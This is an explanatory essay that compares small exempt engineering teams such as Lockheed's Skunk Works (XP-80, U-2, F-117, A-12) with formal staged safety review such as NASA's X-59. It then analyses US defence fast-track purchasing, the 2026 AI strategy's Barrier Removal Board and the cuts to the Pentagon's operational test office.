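# Small fast development teams and formal safety review in high-risk engineering

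## What exempt teams and formal safety reviews are

The Lockheed XP-80 was the prototype of the first jet fighter that the United States built in large numbers. A team at the Lockheed Aircraft Corporation in Burbank, California, designed and built it in 143 days in 1943, and the company received the formal contract about four months after work began. Small teams exempt from many of the rules that other projects must follow have since built some of the most advanced aircraft, spacecraft and weapons. Some of those rules are meant to control spending and others to keep people alive, so it matters which ones a team is exempt from. The same question now applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they build, test and approve their own products.

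### The XP-80 and the exempt team

By the spring of 1943 the US Army Air Forces had reports of a German jet fighter, and their own first jet could barely keep up with propeller aircraft. Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, Lockheed's design chief, offered them a better one within 180 days. Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works® Legacy* describes a handshake deal with "no official submittal process". The official Air Force history, *Encyclopedia of US Air Force Aircraft and Missile Systems* (Knaack, 1978), records a letter contract of 24 June, a short document that let work start before the full terms were settled. The formal contract followed on 16 October and put the cost at $515,000, including a fixed fee of $19,800 for Lockheed. The Army therefore had a written agreement almost from the start, but postponed the slow part of the purchasing process.

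Johnson also avoided his own company's procedures. According to Air & Space's *Shooting Star*, he built a workshop around a shack near the wind tunnel, took staff from all over the plant and covered part of the site with a rented circus tent. HistoryNet puts the team at 128 engineers and fabricators. The group became known as the Skunk Works, after a foul-smelling still in a newspaper comic strip.

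An exempt team is a development team formally released from some, but not all, of the procurement, reporting or review rules that bind other projects. The XP-80, for example, still went through a mock-up inspection on 20–22 July, less than a month after the letter contract. The inspection led to only a few immediate changes.

Lockheed Martin's famous count of 143 days for the XP-80, which Knaack puts at 145, doesn't include any flying. The engine came from Britain on 2 November, and according to Ortensie's *75th Anniversary of the P-80*, an engine accident on 17 November stopped the planned first flight. The aircraft's air-intake ducts had collapsed at full throttle and gone into the engine. The British engineer who delivered the engine had warned that the skin of the ducts was too thin, but Lockheed's engineers had ignored him. A second engine arrived at the end of December, and the XP-80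 flew on 8 January 1944, 198 days after the letter contract.

Nobody at Lockheed had to answer that warning in writing before the engine ran. A formal safety review would have required an answer.

### A formal safety review, stage by stage

A formal safety review is a required examination of a design or operation, with written evidence and a recorded decision to proceed, change or stop. It ends in a sign-off, the recorded approval required before the next step can begin. A large project goes through several reviews. NASA's X-59, a research aircraft designed to reduce the sonic boom to a quiet thump, is a convenient example because the modern Skunk Works built it and NASA reviewed it in the ordinary way.

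The sequence starts with requirements. NASA's *Standing Review Board Handbook* (2023), which covers the agency's space projects, puts a System Requirements Review near the beginning, before there is a detailed design. This stage is meant to catch wrong or missing requirements, because a machine can meet its specification and still do the wrong job or carry a hazard for which nobody wrote down a limit. Such mistakes cost far less to correct on paper than after the machine is built.

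Design review comes next, usually in two rounds. In the preliminary review, reviewers judge whether the chosen concept can meet the requirements. In the critical design review, they judge whether the detailed design is complete enough to build. They look for errors in the calculations, parts that will not fit or work together, and hazards that the designers assumed would not arise. The X-59 passed its critical design review in September 2019. The project manager told NASA that the design was "mature enough to continue into the next phase", and an independent board was then to report its own findings before managers decided. NASA cleared the aircraft for final assembly after a meeting of senior managers at its headquarters. The stages can overlap even in an ordinary project, and workers had begun building parts of the X-59 before the design review.

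Component tests check each part separately against its specification. They catch weak or defective parts before a failure can damage the rest of the system. The X-59's designers reduced the risk of such failures by using the landing gear from an F-16 fighter, the canopy from a T-38 trainer and the control stick from an F-117.

Whole-system tests look for faults that appear only when an aircraft's parts work together, even if each part works on its own. "None of these systems have ever worked and played together before," the chairman of the X-59's airworthiness board told NASA. The project planned to run the engine with the systems connected and to test whether one system's electrical signals would interfere with another's. NASA reports that by September 2025, before the first flight, the aircraft's recording system had produced more than 8,000 files over 237 days. The XP-80's ducts failed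 at this same stage, when an engine first ran at full power behind them.

Inspection checks whether the aircraft as built matches its drawings. It catches bad workmanship, missing parts and changes that nobody recorded. In August 2025 a crew in protective suits checked the X-59's supply of hydrazine, a toxic fuel that can restart the engine in flight.

The last stage is approval to operate, which for the X-59 involved three boards. A Flight Readiness Review board of independent NASA experts examined the team's analysis of hazards to the public and staff. An airworthiness board would then check how the team had responded and advise the director of NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center, who signs the airworthiness certificate. A third board would hear the plan and risks for the test flights before signing a flight request. This stage is meant to catch problems left unresolved in earlier stages,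 such as a known problem that everyone thought someone else had resolved.

### Who reviews, and who may bend a rule

Independent review is done by people whose pay, promotion and orders do not come from the project. NASA's handbook sets specific tests for this independence. A civil servant may not sit on a review board if his or her supervisors are in the chain of command for decisions about the project. Board members must declare their financial interests, but a holding below roughly $15,000 need not disqualify them. Senior officials can waive a conflict of interest when someone's expertise is essential.

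This kind of independence does not give a review board authority over the decision. NASA's standing boards only report and recommend, and a separate official makes the decision and signs it. The X-59's project manager said of the Flight Readiness Review that "it's not a pass-fail". Some boards in the chain are also not fully independent. The X-59's airworthiness board included senior leaders from Lockheed Martin, which built the aircraft. Anyone who hears that a project "had independent review" should probably ask who sat on the board, who signed the decision, and whether the signer could have refused.

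A waiver is written permission to skip a specific requirement on a specific project. Under an older edition of NASA's rules, described in NASA's *Waiver Process*, a project that wanted to waive a technical requirement had to apply to a Technical Authority, an official responsible for the requirement and separate from the project's management. NASA's *Waiver FAQs* give a practical reason for also telling the next level up, which is that someone there may be relying on the requirement without the project's knowledge. For example, if a team gets permission to test a valve for 1,000 cycles instead of 10,000, a risk analysis done elsewhere may still be based on 10,000.

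Change control is the practice of recording each design change, checking what it affects and approving it before it is built. Two changes to the P-80 show why this matters. Early in 1944 the Army asked for a version with an American engine a third more powerful, and the airframe grew two feet longer and 25 percent heavier. Johnson thought the result so close to the original that he asked his test pilot, Tony LeVier, to take half of his usual $5,000 for the first flight. According to Air & Space, LeVier reported oversensitive pitch control, trouble with thrust and flaps, and a cockpit temperature of 180 degrees Fahrenheit. Johnson then made sure he got the full fee. In October 1944 Lockheed's chief test pilot, Milo Burcham, died after his engine failed on takeoff. The aircraft had a newly installed emergency fuel pump, and nobody had briefed him on it.

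### Three exemptions that people confuse

When people say that a team "cut the red tape", they may mean any of three quite different things.

An exemption from purchasing rules can let a team start work before the parties agree on a price, skip competitive bidding or file fewer cost reports. The XP-80 project clearly had this exemption. The risk is mostly financial, because the customer may overpay or pick the wrong supplier.

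An exemption from technical standards changes what the team must build. Standards specify the strength of a structure, the quality of a weld or the number of backup systems, and many are based on what went wrong on earlier machines. Some are out of date or make no sense for a new kind of vehicle, so a project can have good reasons to depart from them. It can do so openly, through waivers, and one of the working rules that Johnson later wrote down calls for an agreed list of the military specifications that a team will knowingly not meet.

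A team exempt from independent safety approval decides for itself whether its product is safe enough to use. It may follow every relevant standard, but it alone judges whether it has done so. It lacks an outside reviewer who can notice a mistake that the whole team shares, or who has no deadline to meet.

A team can have the purchasing exemption without the approval exemption. A customer can hire a small group on a letter contract, leave it alone for months, and still refuse to let anyone fly until a board has seen the evidence. The same people tend to ask for both exemptions and give delay as the reason, so the two are often treated as one. But contract signatures and airworthiness signatures serve different purposes, even though waiting for either can delay a project, and a team's success without one is very little evidence that it could do without the other. Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works,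 which is famous for working outside the normal system, built the X-59, and the aircraft still needed NASA's signatures before it could fly.

### What speed costs, and who pays

Every exemption trades the chance of harm against time, money and performance. A team that drops a test saves weeks and wages, and may keep an ambitious design that a cautious reviewer would have made more conservative, but it accepts a greater chance that something fails in use. The benefits and the risk usually fall on different people.

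Time mattered most to American bomber crews. Air & Space reports that in January 1945 German jets shot down an entire squadron of 12 US bombers, so a slower review of the P-80 could also have led to deaths. This is the best argument for haste, and people who defend review sometimes forget it. The days Johnson saved did not help those crews, however, because a shortage of parts and engines kept all but two P-80s out of the war, and those two flew only limited reconnaissance missions in Italy.

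Taxpayers paid for the prototype, the production aircraft at $75,913 each for the first 500, and $8.5 million of work in 1947 and 1948 to modernise aircraft already delivered, including fixes for canopy problems. The pilots who would fly the aircraft in combat benefited from its performance. The generals who set the pace did not fly it, and test pilots were the first to face the danger. At least seven of them died, counting the deaths in the magazine's account. Lockheed lost people too, including Burcham, so the company also risked the lives of its own staff.

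### Prototypes, production and people outside the project

The XP-80 itself had an uneventful career. It passed 500 miles an hour in level flight, was used for some pilot familiarisation and went to a museum store in November 1946. Johnson's methods look good if judged by that aircraft, but the production aircraft had far more trouble. The Army ordered 1,000 of them on 4 April 1944, about two months before the version with the new engine first flew. This was an example of concurrency, which means starting production or use before development and testing are finished. Knaack notes that there was no full engineering inspection until November 1945, on the 126th aircraft, because workers had made the early ones practically by hand and they were hardly typical of later ones. The inspectors found a number of deficiencies. In 1946 the P-80 had the highest accident rate in the Army Air Forces, with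 36 crashes between March and September alone.

It is hard to say how much of this came from haste, because jets were new, the engines came from other companies, and Knaack blames inexperienced pilots for part of it. But the record shows that a good prototype is weak evidence about a production run. An expert who expects trouble flies the prototype a few times from a remote field. Ordinary pilots fly the many production copies, which can all share the same defect. If one flight in a thousand ended in a fatal crash, to use an invented figure, a prototype that made 50 flights would have about a 5 percent chance of killing its pilot, which a brave person might accept in wartime. At the same rate, five hundred aircraft that made 100 flights each would have about 50 fatal crashes.

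People outside the project also need separate treatment, because they can't refuse the risk. A test pilot knows roughly what he is getting into and can refuse. "If I'm not comfortable, I'm not getting in," the X-59's lead test pilot told NASA. The residents of North Hollywood had no such choice on 6 August 1945, when Major Richard Bong, the highest-scoring American fighter ace of the war, lost control of a new P-80 just after takeoff. The aircraft crashed in a small field between city streets, killing Bong and burning everything within 300 feet.

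After the crash, General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, grounded the P-80 and ordered an informal review in which five aircraft were checked from end to end and flown for 50 hours each. His order also said, "There will not be an accident." There was none, but Air & Space calls the flights some of the least taxing in the history of the test centre. The trial could reassure Congress, but forbidding accidents made it a poor way to find faults, and the 36 crashes came the following year.

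A project can belong to more than one of these groups. The X-59 is a single prototype with a willing pilot, and its team might have asked to approve its own flights for those reasons. The aircraft is also meant to fly over people who have no part in the project, and NASA's first flight board had to consider their safety along with the pilot's.

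## How a project is released from procurement rules and review

Only someone with authority over a rule can release a project from it, so the scope of an exemption depends largely on who made the rule. In US military purchasing, Congress passes statutes, the executive branch writes regulations to carry them out, and the Department of Defense adds its own instructions and manuals. A defence secretary can set aside a department manual with a memo, but needs permission from Congress to depart from a statute, either in the statute itself or in a separate law for faster purchasing. A project can also be so secret that most of the people who would apply the rules never hear of it.

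### Secrecy

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) relied on secrecy in the 1950s to buy the U-2, a spy plane that could fly above Soviet air defences. President Eisenhower approved the project in late 1954 and put the CIA in charge, with help from the Air Force. A 1949 law let the CIA's director account for confidential spending with only his own certificate. The agency could therefore hire Kelly Johnson's group at Lockheed without advertising for bids or explaining the purchase to the usual auditors. Lockheed's contract still set a fixed price for 20 aircraft, delivery dates and required performance, but Johnson made most of the engineering decisions.

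The same group later built the F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft, as a special access programme. Such a programme admits only people on an approved list, and a high security clearance alone isn't enough. An auditor or tester who isn't on the list can't ask questions about the programme. The F-117 still had overseers, who were fewer but far more senior than those of an ordinary aircraft. *Assessment of Accelerated Acquisition of Defense Programs* (Van Atta, Kneece and Lippitz, 2016) describes a four-year "crash" programme overseen directly by the defence secretary's office, and in particular by the secretary himself.

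*Application of F-117 Acquisition Strategy to Other Programs*, a report for the non-profit research organisation RAND, examines the common argument that ordinary programmes should copy secret ones because secret ones buy weapons more efficiently. In it, Smith, Shulman and Leonard (1996) studied how the government had bought the F-117. They concluded that few other programmes could reproduce its special circumstances, and that they shouldn't try to. But they thought other programmes could and should adopt two of its features. The first was delegated authority, which lets the office running the programme make more decisions without asking its superiors, and the second was a contract with very few performance requirements.

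Smith and colleagues added that both features need a lot of mutual trust, among government agencies and between the government and the contractor, a condition that admirers of secret programmes tend to leave out. A lack of such trust had produced many of the controls that the government waived for the F-117. A cost audit, for example, lets a customer deal with a company that it doesn't trust. The customer loses little by dropping the audit for a company it has good reason to trust, but dropping it for everyone would leave the customer unprotected against untrustworthy suppliers. Trust also protects better against cheating than against honest mistakes, such as the one that brought down an F-117 on takeoff in 1982.

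The RAND study covers one famous success, so it can't show how often the same methods fail. Van Atta and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the Pentagon, found 18 accelerated programmes among about 330 major purchases since 1975 and studied 11 of them, including failures. The Army's Future Combat System had strong backing from the top, but the defence secretary cancelled it after the Army had spent more than $10 billion. Van Atta and colleagues think the successful programmes differed because their managers adjusted the requirements to the technology available and they faced no large technical hurdles. This seems to support RAND's preference for short lists of requirements, because a team with only a few binding targets can give up the features that would delay it. It gives much less support to the idea that a powerful sponsor and a deadline are enough.

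### Fast-track purchasing law

Congress has also passed laws that let the department buy things faster without hiding the purchases. An other transaction agreement, for example, is a deal outside the standard federal purchasing rules, in which officials and a company negotiate most of the terms. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reports that such agreements can attract companies that have never worked for the military (GAO, 2025). Officials told the auditors that the agreements are flexible during prototype work but give the government less oversight of a contractor's costs. Using one does not by itself exempt a weapon from testing.

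The department committed over $16 billion to prototypes this way in fiscal year 2024. GAO found that the department doesn't know how many of those prototypes led to production, because it doesn't systematically track the ones that move to a standard contract. That is a large gap, since 10 of the 18 weapon systems GAO sampled planned to make that move, though the sample was too small to represent the whole department. Without records of these moves, nobody can say whether the exemption has delivered weapons sooner. The department has agreed to start keeping them.

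The other main fast track is the middle tier of acquisition, for prototypes and new equipment that the department intends to finish within five years. It is meant to avoid the long delays of major weapon programmes. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the average time for these programmes to deliver a capability has risen to more than 12 years. The department plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 of its most expensive middle-tier programmes.

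A five-year limit cannot make an unproven technology work, though. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered the middle tier with immature technologies. Of eight current middle-tier programmes that GAO examined, seven still had technologies that needed more development. Some programmes finish their time in the middle tier without producing anything that troops can use, and then need more years elsewhere. GAO recommended that the department require teams to prove their technologies before they enter or develop them separately, and the department agreed.

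Because of a gap in the law, exempting a middle-tier programme from purchasing rules can also exempt it from independent safety review, even if nobody intended this. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 to oversee tests of whether new weapons work in realistic combat conditions. The office's legal duties centre on major defence acquisition programmes, which exclude the middle tier. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more middle-tier work, yet in February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts. Staff in the office warned GAO that the armed services could use the middle tier to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require, though GAO did not name a programme that had done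 so.

### The Barrier Removal Board

A waiver board can release many projects from a rule, one request at a time. The current example is the Barrier Removal Board of the US defence department, which has called itself the Department of War since late 2025. Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the board's creation in an artificial intelligence strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. The board meets monthly under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. It can waive "non-statutory requirements" and escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution.

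Hegseth's memo lists "blockers" that he wants removed, including contracting and hiring rules, limits on data sharing, "test and evaluation and certification", and authorisations to operate, the sign-offs software needs to run on a military network. The list mixes purchasing rules with safety and security checks, and the memo contains no separate criteria for waiving the checks.

The main limit on the board is that it can waive only non-statutory requirements, not acts of Congress. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen provisions on AI in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. Some of these speed up adoption and others require standards. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy officer's paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, lists several duties that the board therefore cannot waive. The department must write a cybersecurity policy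 for AI that covers threats such as tampering with models, and a team drawn from several offices must develop testing procedures and performance standards.

Much testing practice is set by rules below the level of statute. For example, a 2024 department manual requires the government to test an AI system on data independent of the contractor's training data, because a model can do well on examples it has already seen and badly on new ones. This is basic good practice, but the board could presumably waive it unless a law separately requires it.

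The strategy also creates seven "Pace-Setting Projects", which are meant to show the rest of the department how to work faster:

- Swarm Forge pairs combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with AI.
- Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, for work that runs from campaign planning to strikes.
- Ender's Foundry builds AI-enabled simulations.
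- Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant is about using AI to put changing pressure on adversaries instead of relying on fixed military postures.
- GenAI.mil gives commercial AI models to the department's three million staff.
- Enterprise Agents develops a standard way to use AI agents in office work.

Each project has a single accountable leader, who must show progress every month to the deputy secretary and to the same under secretary who set up the board. Hegseth wrote that "small, accountable teams will win over process", which is close to Johnson's view of aircraft design. But under the memo, the same board handles obstacles to projects whose failures could do very different amounts of harm. An agent that misfiles an invoice creates a few hours of extra work, while one that helps to choose targets could get civilians killed.

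It also requires the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this ability a main criterion in future purchases. Courtney reports that just getting the authorisation to operate routinely takes three to six months or longer. An AI system authorised for the Army's office network needs a separate assessment before soldiers can use it in the field. To meet the 30-day deadline, the department would have to make the authorisation process several times faster, skip parts of it, or accept earlier approvals of similar systems.

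### The case for speed and the case against the board

Hegseth starts from the claim that military AI is a race. He thinks commercial models improve so quickly that troops who wait for the normal process will always be using old ones. He argues that the newer models are also "more robust", which would mean that slow approval keeps less reliable software in use. In the memo he concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a system does what people intend. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth told an audience at SpaceX that the department now treats barriers to AI development as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

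Good historical evidence supports part of this. Mine-resistant vehicles probably saved many American lives in Iraq and Afghanistan, but according to Van Atta and colleagues they reached the troops late because of bureaucratic obstacles that only the defence secretary could overcome. Even critics of the AI strategy accept that some rules needed to be removed. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, call the removal of non-statutory barriers "long overdue", but they complain that the department has not built up the staff, policies and test facilities it needs to use AI widely.

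Jessica Tillipman, a law professor at George Washington University, raises a more basic objection. The memo's standard contract language would let the military put a supplier's AI to "any lawful use", and she told Kirkland (2026), in *Professor*, that "oversight becomes something the government must justify adding." The same shift happens when a department calls testing a blocker. At NASA, a project that wants a waiver has to justify it, but in such a department the testers have to justify their work, and oversight becomes an exception to negotiate project by project.

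She also noted that the memo does not mention compensating controls, which are safeguards that replace the protection a waiver removes. For instance, a team that skips a test before release might limit the system to 50 users for the first month and check every output.

The board's place in the department strengthens the objection. The under secretary who runs it is also the department's chief technology officer. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), he leads the group of organisations that includes the AI office responsible for the 30-day target. He also oversees the CTO Action Group, a second body that clears blockers. The review is therefore not independent in any useful sense, because the official who can waive a requirement is also responsible for the speed of the projects the waiver would apply to.

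None of this proves that the board has made bad decisions, since it may be removing duplicate forms and leaving serious tests alone. Courtney criticises it for doing too little about speed, because it deals with obstacles one by one as they arise and creates no standing route to approval. He prefers a certification path with several levels of assurance and common standards of evidence, so that the Navy does not have to start again on a system the Air Force has already tested. That would probably save more time than a monthly meeting, and would keep the tests.

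As of December 2026 the department does not appear to have published any list of what the board has waived, so outsiders can't tell whether the board has removed a redundant form or a test of a targeting system. There is also little public evidence of the promised speed. The Pace-Setting Projects had six months, until July, to give their first demonstrations. In August, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the department had missed this deadline and made no statement on the projects' status. The missed deadline suggests that paperwork was not the only thing holding the projects back, but it doesn't show that the approach has failed, since ordinary programmes often miss their deadlines too.

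Political pressure increased in June, when the president signed a national security memorandum that again called for new models within a month. The memorandum also made assurance, the work of checking that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it assigned no office or money to this work. The Pentagon's existing office for responsible AI had little capacity to take on more. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that it had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026.

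### The test office after the 2025 cuts

A government can also weaken review by cutting the number of reviewers, without waiving any rules. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office, which also wrote the AI testing manual, to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. He eliminated all but one of its senior executive posts and ended its contractor support within seven days. He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

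The cut was somewhat smaller than the authorised numbers suggest, because only 82 civilians and 12 military staff were working at the office before the order. The office had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. The cut was still severe. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined its effects between January and June 2026. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, after several years between 237 and 266. Some of the fall had other causes. Defense News reports that some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and that the office decided others no longer needed its oversight.

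The remaining staff told the auditors that they each had more programmes, often in fields they didn't know well, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. They also lost access to a central store of test data for about two months because support from the contractor that managed it had ended. The office lost senior executives too. Its deputy directors had held a rank roughly equal to that of a two-star general, so they could argue with the heads of weapon programmes on fairly equal terms, but mid-level civilians took over their roles. The office protected some of its work and set up new units for cyber and space.

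In the authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. Members of the armed services committees asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts in a letter of 12 August 2026, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The signatories are open critics of the reorganisation, but they cite the auditors' findings page by page. They also complained that all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. According to GAO (2026), the department still hadn't given Congress an analysis to justify the cuts as of May, and the office was studying its own workload in June.

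GAO concluded that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not confirm a case of this happening. A year is a short time in weapons development, and most of the programmes that left the list will not see combat for years, if ever. A smaller office that publishes less will also find and report fewer faults, even if the weapons are no better.

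## How small teams build quickly

An exemption removes obstacles, but a team still has to organise itself to use the freedom. Kelly Johnson set out his method in 14 rules, based on the early Skunk Works projects. Nicolai (1997) presented all 14, with the company's reason for each, in *Skunk Works Lessons Learned*, a paper for a NATO symposium on the cost of weapons. Leland Nicolai worked at the Skunk Works, so his paper is a good guide to what the company believes but weaker evidence that it is right. He gives no loss figures for any aircraft, although DarkStar, a stealthy reconnaissance drone he lists among the great achievements, had crashed the year before. Lockheed Martin reports that the rules are still in use.

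### What the 14 rules speed up, and what they weaken

Rule 1 gives one manager practically complete control of a programme and has him report to a division president or higher. At Lockheed, his control covers engineering, manufacturing, testing, quality assurance, schedule and budget. In an ordinary company, a decision that affects three departments may have to wait for three department heads, but under this rule one manager can make it. The rule also puts inspectors and testers under the manager responsible for the deadline, so they have to persuade him if they want to stop the work.

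A lot therefore depends on whether the manager listens. Johnson owed his start to a boss who did. As a student at the University of Michigan, he thought a new Lockheed airliner was unstable, but his professor and Lockheed's president accepted the wind-tunnel results, and the report went to the company without his objection. According to *Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works*, an essay that draws on Johnson's memoir, he repeated the criticism as soon as Lockheed hired him. The chief engineer sent him back to the wind tunnel, where he found a solution on the 72nd run. Ten years later, Johnson's team did not listen to the British engineer who warned them about the XP-80's air ducts.

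Three rules keep the team small. Lockheed and the customer each have a small project office (Rule 2), the project uses 10 to 25 percent as many people as a normal one (Rule 3), and a manager's pay does not depend on how many people he supervises (Rule 14). The pay rule matters because managers in many organisations get ahead by building bigger departments. A small group needs fewer meetings and handovers, but it also has fewer people who might notice a mistake, and each of them has more to do. The CIA's official history (1992) records that the first U-2 engineers worked 45 hours a week, which soon rose to 65. Some of the speed therefore came from longer hours, and tired engineers probably make more mistakes.

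Three more rules concern paperwork. The team writes as few reports as possible (Rule 5), reviews its costs once a month (Rule 6) and agrees the specification with the customer before signing the contract (Rule 10). This saves engineers weeks of writing documents and officials weeks of commenting on them. But it weakens any check by people who weren't involved at the time, such as an outside reviewer or an engineer who joins two years later.

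Nicolai measures the saving by the length of each aircraft's specification, which was 35 pages for the U-2, 62 for the F-117 and one for DarkStar. The DarkStar specification set only one firm number, a price of $10 million per aircraft. The Pentagon's research agency asked for the best altitude, endurance and stealth that Lockheed could offer at that price.

The F-117's longer document still contained only three guaranteed figures: how visible the aircraft was to radar, how accurately it dropped its weapons and how far it could fly on a mission. Everything else was a goal that Lockheed could trade away. RAND's study of the F-117 recommended such short lists to other programmes. None of the three guarantees concerned how often the aircraft would crash, so a reviewer who wanted to object on safety grounds would have had to find a standard elsewhere.

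Rule 4 calls for a simple drawing system that makes changes easy. On the U-2, Johnson placed his engineers and draftsmen within 50 feet of the assembly line. When mechanics ran into a problem, they gathered around the drafting tables with the engineers, who marked the change on the drawing in pencil. According to the CIA, they could generally fix a design problem in hours instead of days or weeks. This weakens change control, because someone whose calculation depends on the old drawing may not hear about the new one. Aircraft can also differ from one another. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990) reports that every F-117 left the factory slightly different from the others, because Lockheed put new equipment into one aircraft first and added it to the rest later.

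The rules on suppliers, inspection and flight testing move work from the government to the contractor. Lockheed chooses its subcontractors with less supervision (Rule 7), uses its own inspection system and leaves basic inspection to suppliers (Rule 8), and makes the first test flights itself (Rule 9). Two sets of inspectors no longer check the same part, and the people who designed an aircraft learn directly from flying it. Johnson thought a company without flight-testing experience would soon lose the ability to design anything. But the customer loses its own early look at the product and has to trust the maker's opinion of it.

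Nicolai defends the inspection rule by saying that quality comes from design and responsible work, not from inspection. The A-12, the CIA's successor to the U-2, is evidence against a strong version of that claim. *Archangel*, the CIA's history of the aircraft (Robarge 2012), reports that workers dropped bolts, pens and metal shavings into the engine housings during assembly. By July 1963 the debris had forced Lockheed to remove engines 18 times. The company introduced X-rays, screens and coveralls without breast pockets. In 1965, as other faults piled up, Johnson moved to the test site and made inspection much stricter. Even so, an A-12 crashed less than 30 seconds after takeoff that December, though the pilot ejected safely. The design was fine, but an electrician had crossed two sets of wires, in effect reversing the controls, and somebody needed to check the wiring.

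Rule 13 restricts outsiders' access to the project, even when the government does not require secrecy. Nicolai calls this a way to avoid costs, since every visitor takes up an engineer's time. But on a secret project, restricting access can also delay the work. Each worker on the F-117 needed a security clearance that took several months, and people waiting for one made harmless-looking parts in a separate shop called "the icebox". Ben Rich, who ran the Skunk Works at the time, said the clearance problem "held us back" (*How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1992).

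Restricted access also keeps out independent reviewers, and it can hide accidents from people who might learn from them. After an A-12 crashed in 1963 because ice had blocked a tube used to measure its airspeed, officials told the press that the aircraft was an F-105 fighter. Witnesses had to sign secrecy agreements.

The last two rules require the customer to pay on time (Rule 11) and the two sides to trust each other and talk every day (Rule 12). Richard Bissell, who ran the U-2 project for the CIA, mailed a cheque to Johnson's home in February 1955, about a week before the parties signed the formal contract. Alan Brown, the first manager of the F-117 programme, said that the Air Force team monitoring him had six officers, "which was delightful". Such arrangements let the two sides settle in minutes by phone what would take weeks by letter. But officers who work with the engineers every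 day, and want the same aircraft to succeed, may stop asking awkward questions.

### The arithmetic of communication

There is a mathematical argument for Johnson's insistence on small numbers. In a group of *n* people, each person can pair with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of possible pairs is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. A group of 30 people has 435 possible pairs and a group of 300 has 44,850, so ten times as many people can have about a hundred times as many conversations.

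This is an upper bound, because no sensible organisation of 300 people expects everyone to talk to everyone else, and managers exist partly to prevent it. Suppose the 300 people work in 30 groups of ten, each led by one of its members. Each group has 45 possible pairs, or 1,350 across all the groups, and the 30 leaders have another 435 among themselves. The total is 1,785, about 4 percent of the upper bound.

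With fewer direct links between people, messages take longer routes. An engineer who needs a change from a mechanic in another group tells his leader, who tells the other leader, who tells the mechanic. Any of them may be busy or get the details slightly wrong. Johnson's engineers could walk 50 feet and ask. His arrangement worked because the people who most needed to talk were few and close together, which matters more than the total number of pairs.

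The formula also doesn't separate the effect of a small team from the effect of a good one. Johnson picked 22 engineers for the XP-80 whom he had worked with and trusted, and Nicolai writes that a small group of designers can often produce three times as many drawings as the average designer. If so, some of the speed came from choosing good engineers. This weakened other projects, since for the U-2 Johnson took engineers off other Lockheed work and couldn't tell their supervisors why. A company can put its best people on one favoured team, but not on every team.

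### How small the teams really were

At the height of the F-117 programme, Lockheed's management team had 20 to 30 people, and Nicolai says the Air Force's office was similar in size. (Brown's six officers may have been only those who dealt with him directly.) The workforce was much larger. Lockheed had at most 340 direct staff on Have Blue, the pair of small demonstrators that came before the F-117. Full development of the F-117 took up to 2,500 people and production up to 4,000. These figures leave out the roughly 500 outside suppliers.

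"Small" therefore often describes the management, not the workforce. A group of 20 to 30 managers has 190 to 435 possible pairs, so they can all know one another and settle most things in person, whereas 4,000 workers have almost eight million pairs. The workforce for the A-12 and its variants was larger still. Robarge puts its peak, in the mid-1960s, at nearly 8,000 workers, who delivered one aircraft a month. The Skunk Works shows that 30 people can run a stealth fighter project, with thousands of others to build the aircraft and a customer who responds quickly. It doesn't show that 30 people can build the aircraft themselves.

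Informal methods that suited the prototype become riskier in production. A pencil change to a drawing is easy to manage when everyone it affects is standing at the same table, but with thousands of workers and hundreds of suppliers, many of the people who depend on the drawing are somewhere else.

### The controls that Lockheed kept

Johnson got rid of bureaucracy but kept a lot of control, which his admirers sometimes overlook. Lockheed formally reviewed each programme every week with all its leading managers, and sometimes made decisions daily on critical problems. It also held formal reviews with the customer every six weeks to three months. The monthly cost review had to cover the expected cost of finishing the programme as well as the money already spent, so that an overrun would not surprise the customer.

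The second half of Rule 5, which people quote less often, requires the team to record important work thoroughly. Lockheed needed such records on the A-12, when some spot-welded titanium wing panels failed within six or seven weeks while others lasted indefinitely. The bad panels dated from the summer, a pattern Lockheed could find only because it knew when each panel was made. In summer, the city of Burbank put more chlorine in its water to prevent algae, and Lockheed was washing the panels in that water. The problem went away when it switched to distilled water.

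The team also borrowed existing parts and designs where it could. The F-117 had engines based on those of the F/A-18 fighter, flight-control computers from the F-16, a navigation system from the B-52 bomber and the same type of brakes as a Gulfstream business jet. This let the engineers concentrate on stealth, and other programmes had already found many of the faults in those parts through years of testing. Even so, many of the avionics problems appeared only once the F-117 was flying.

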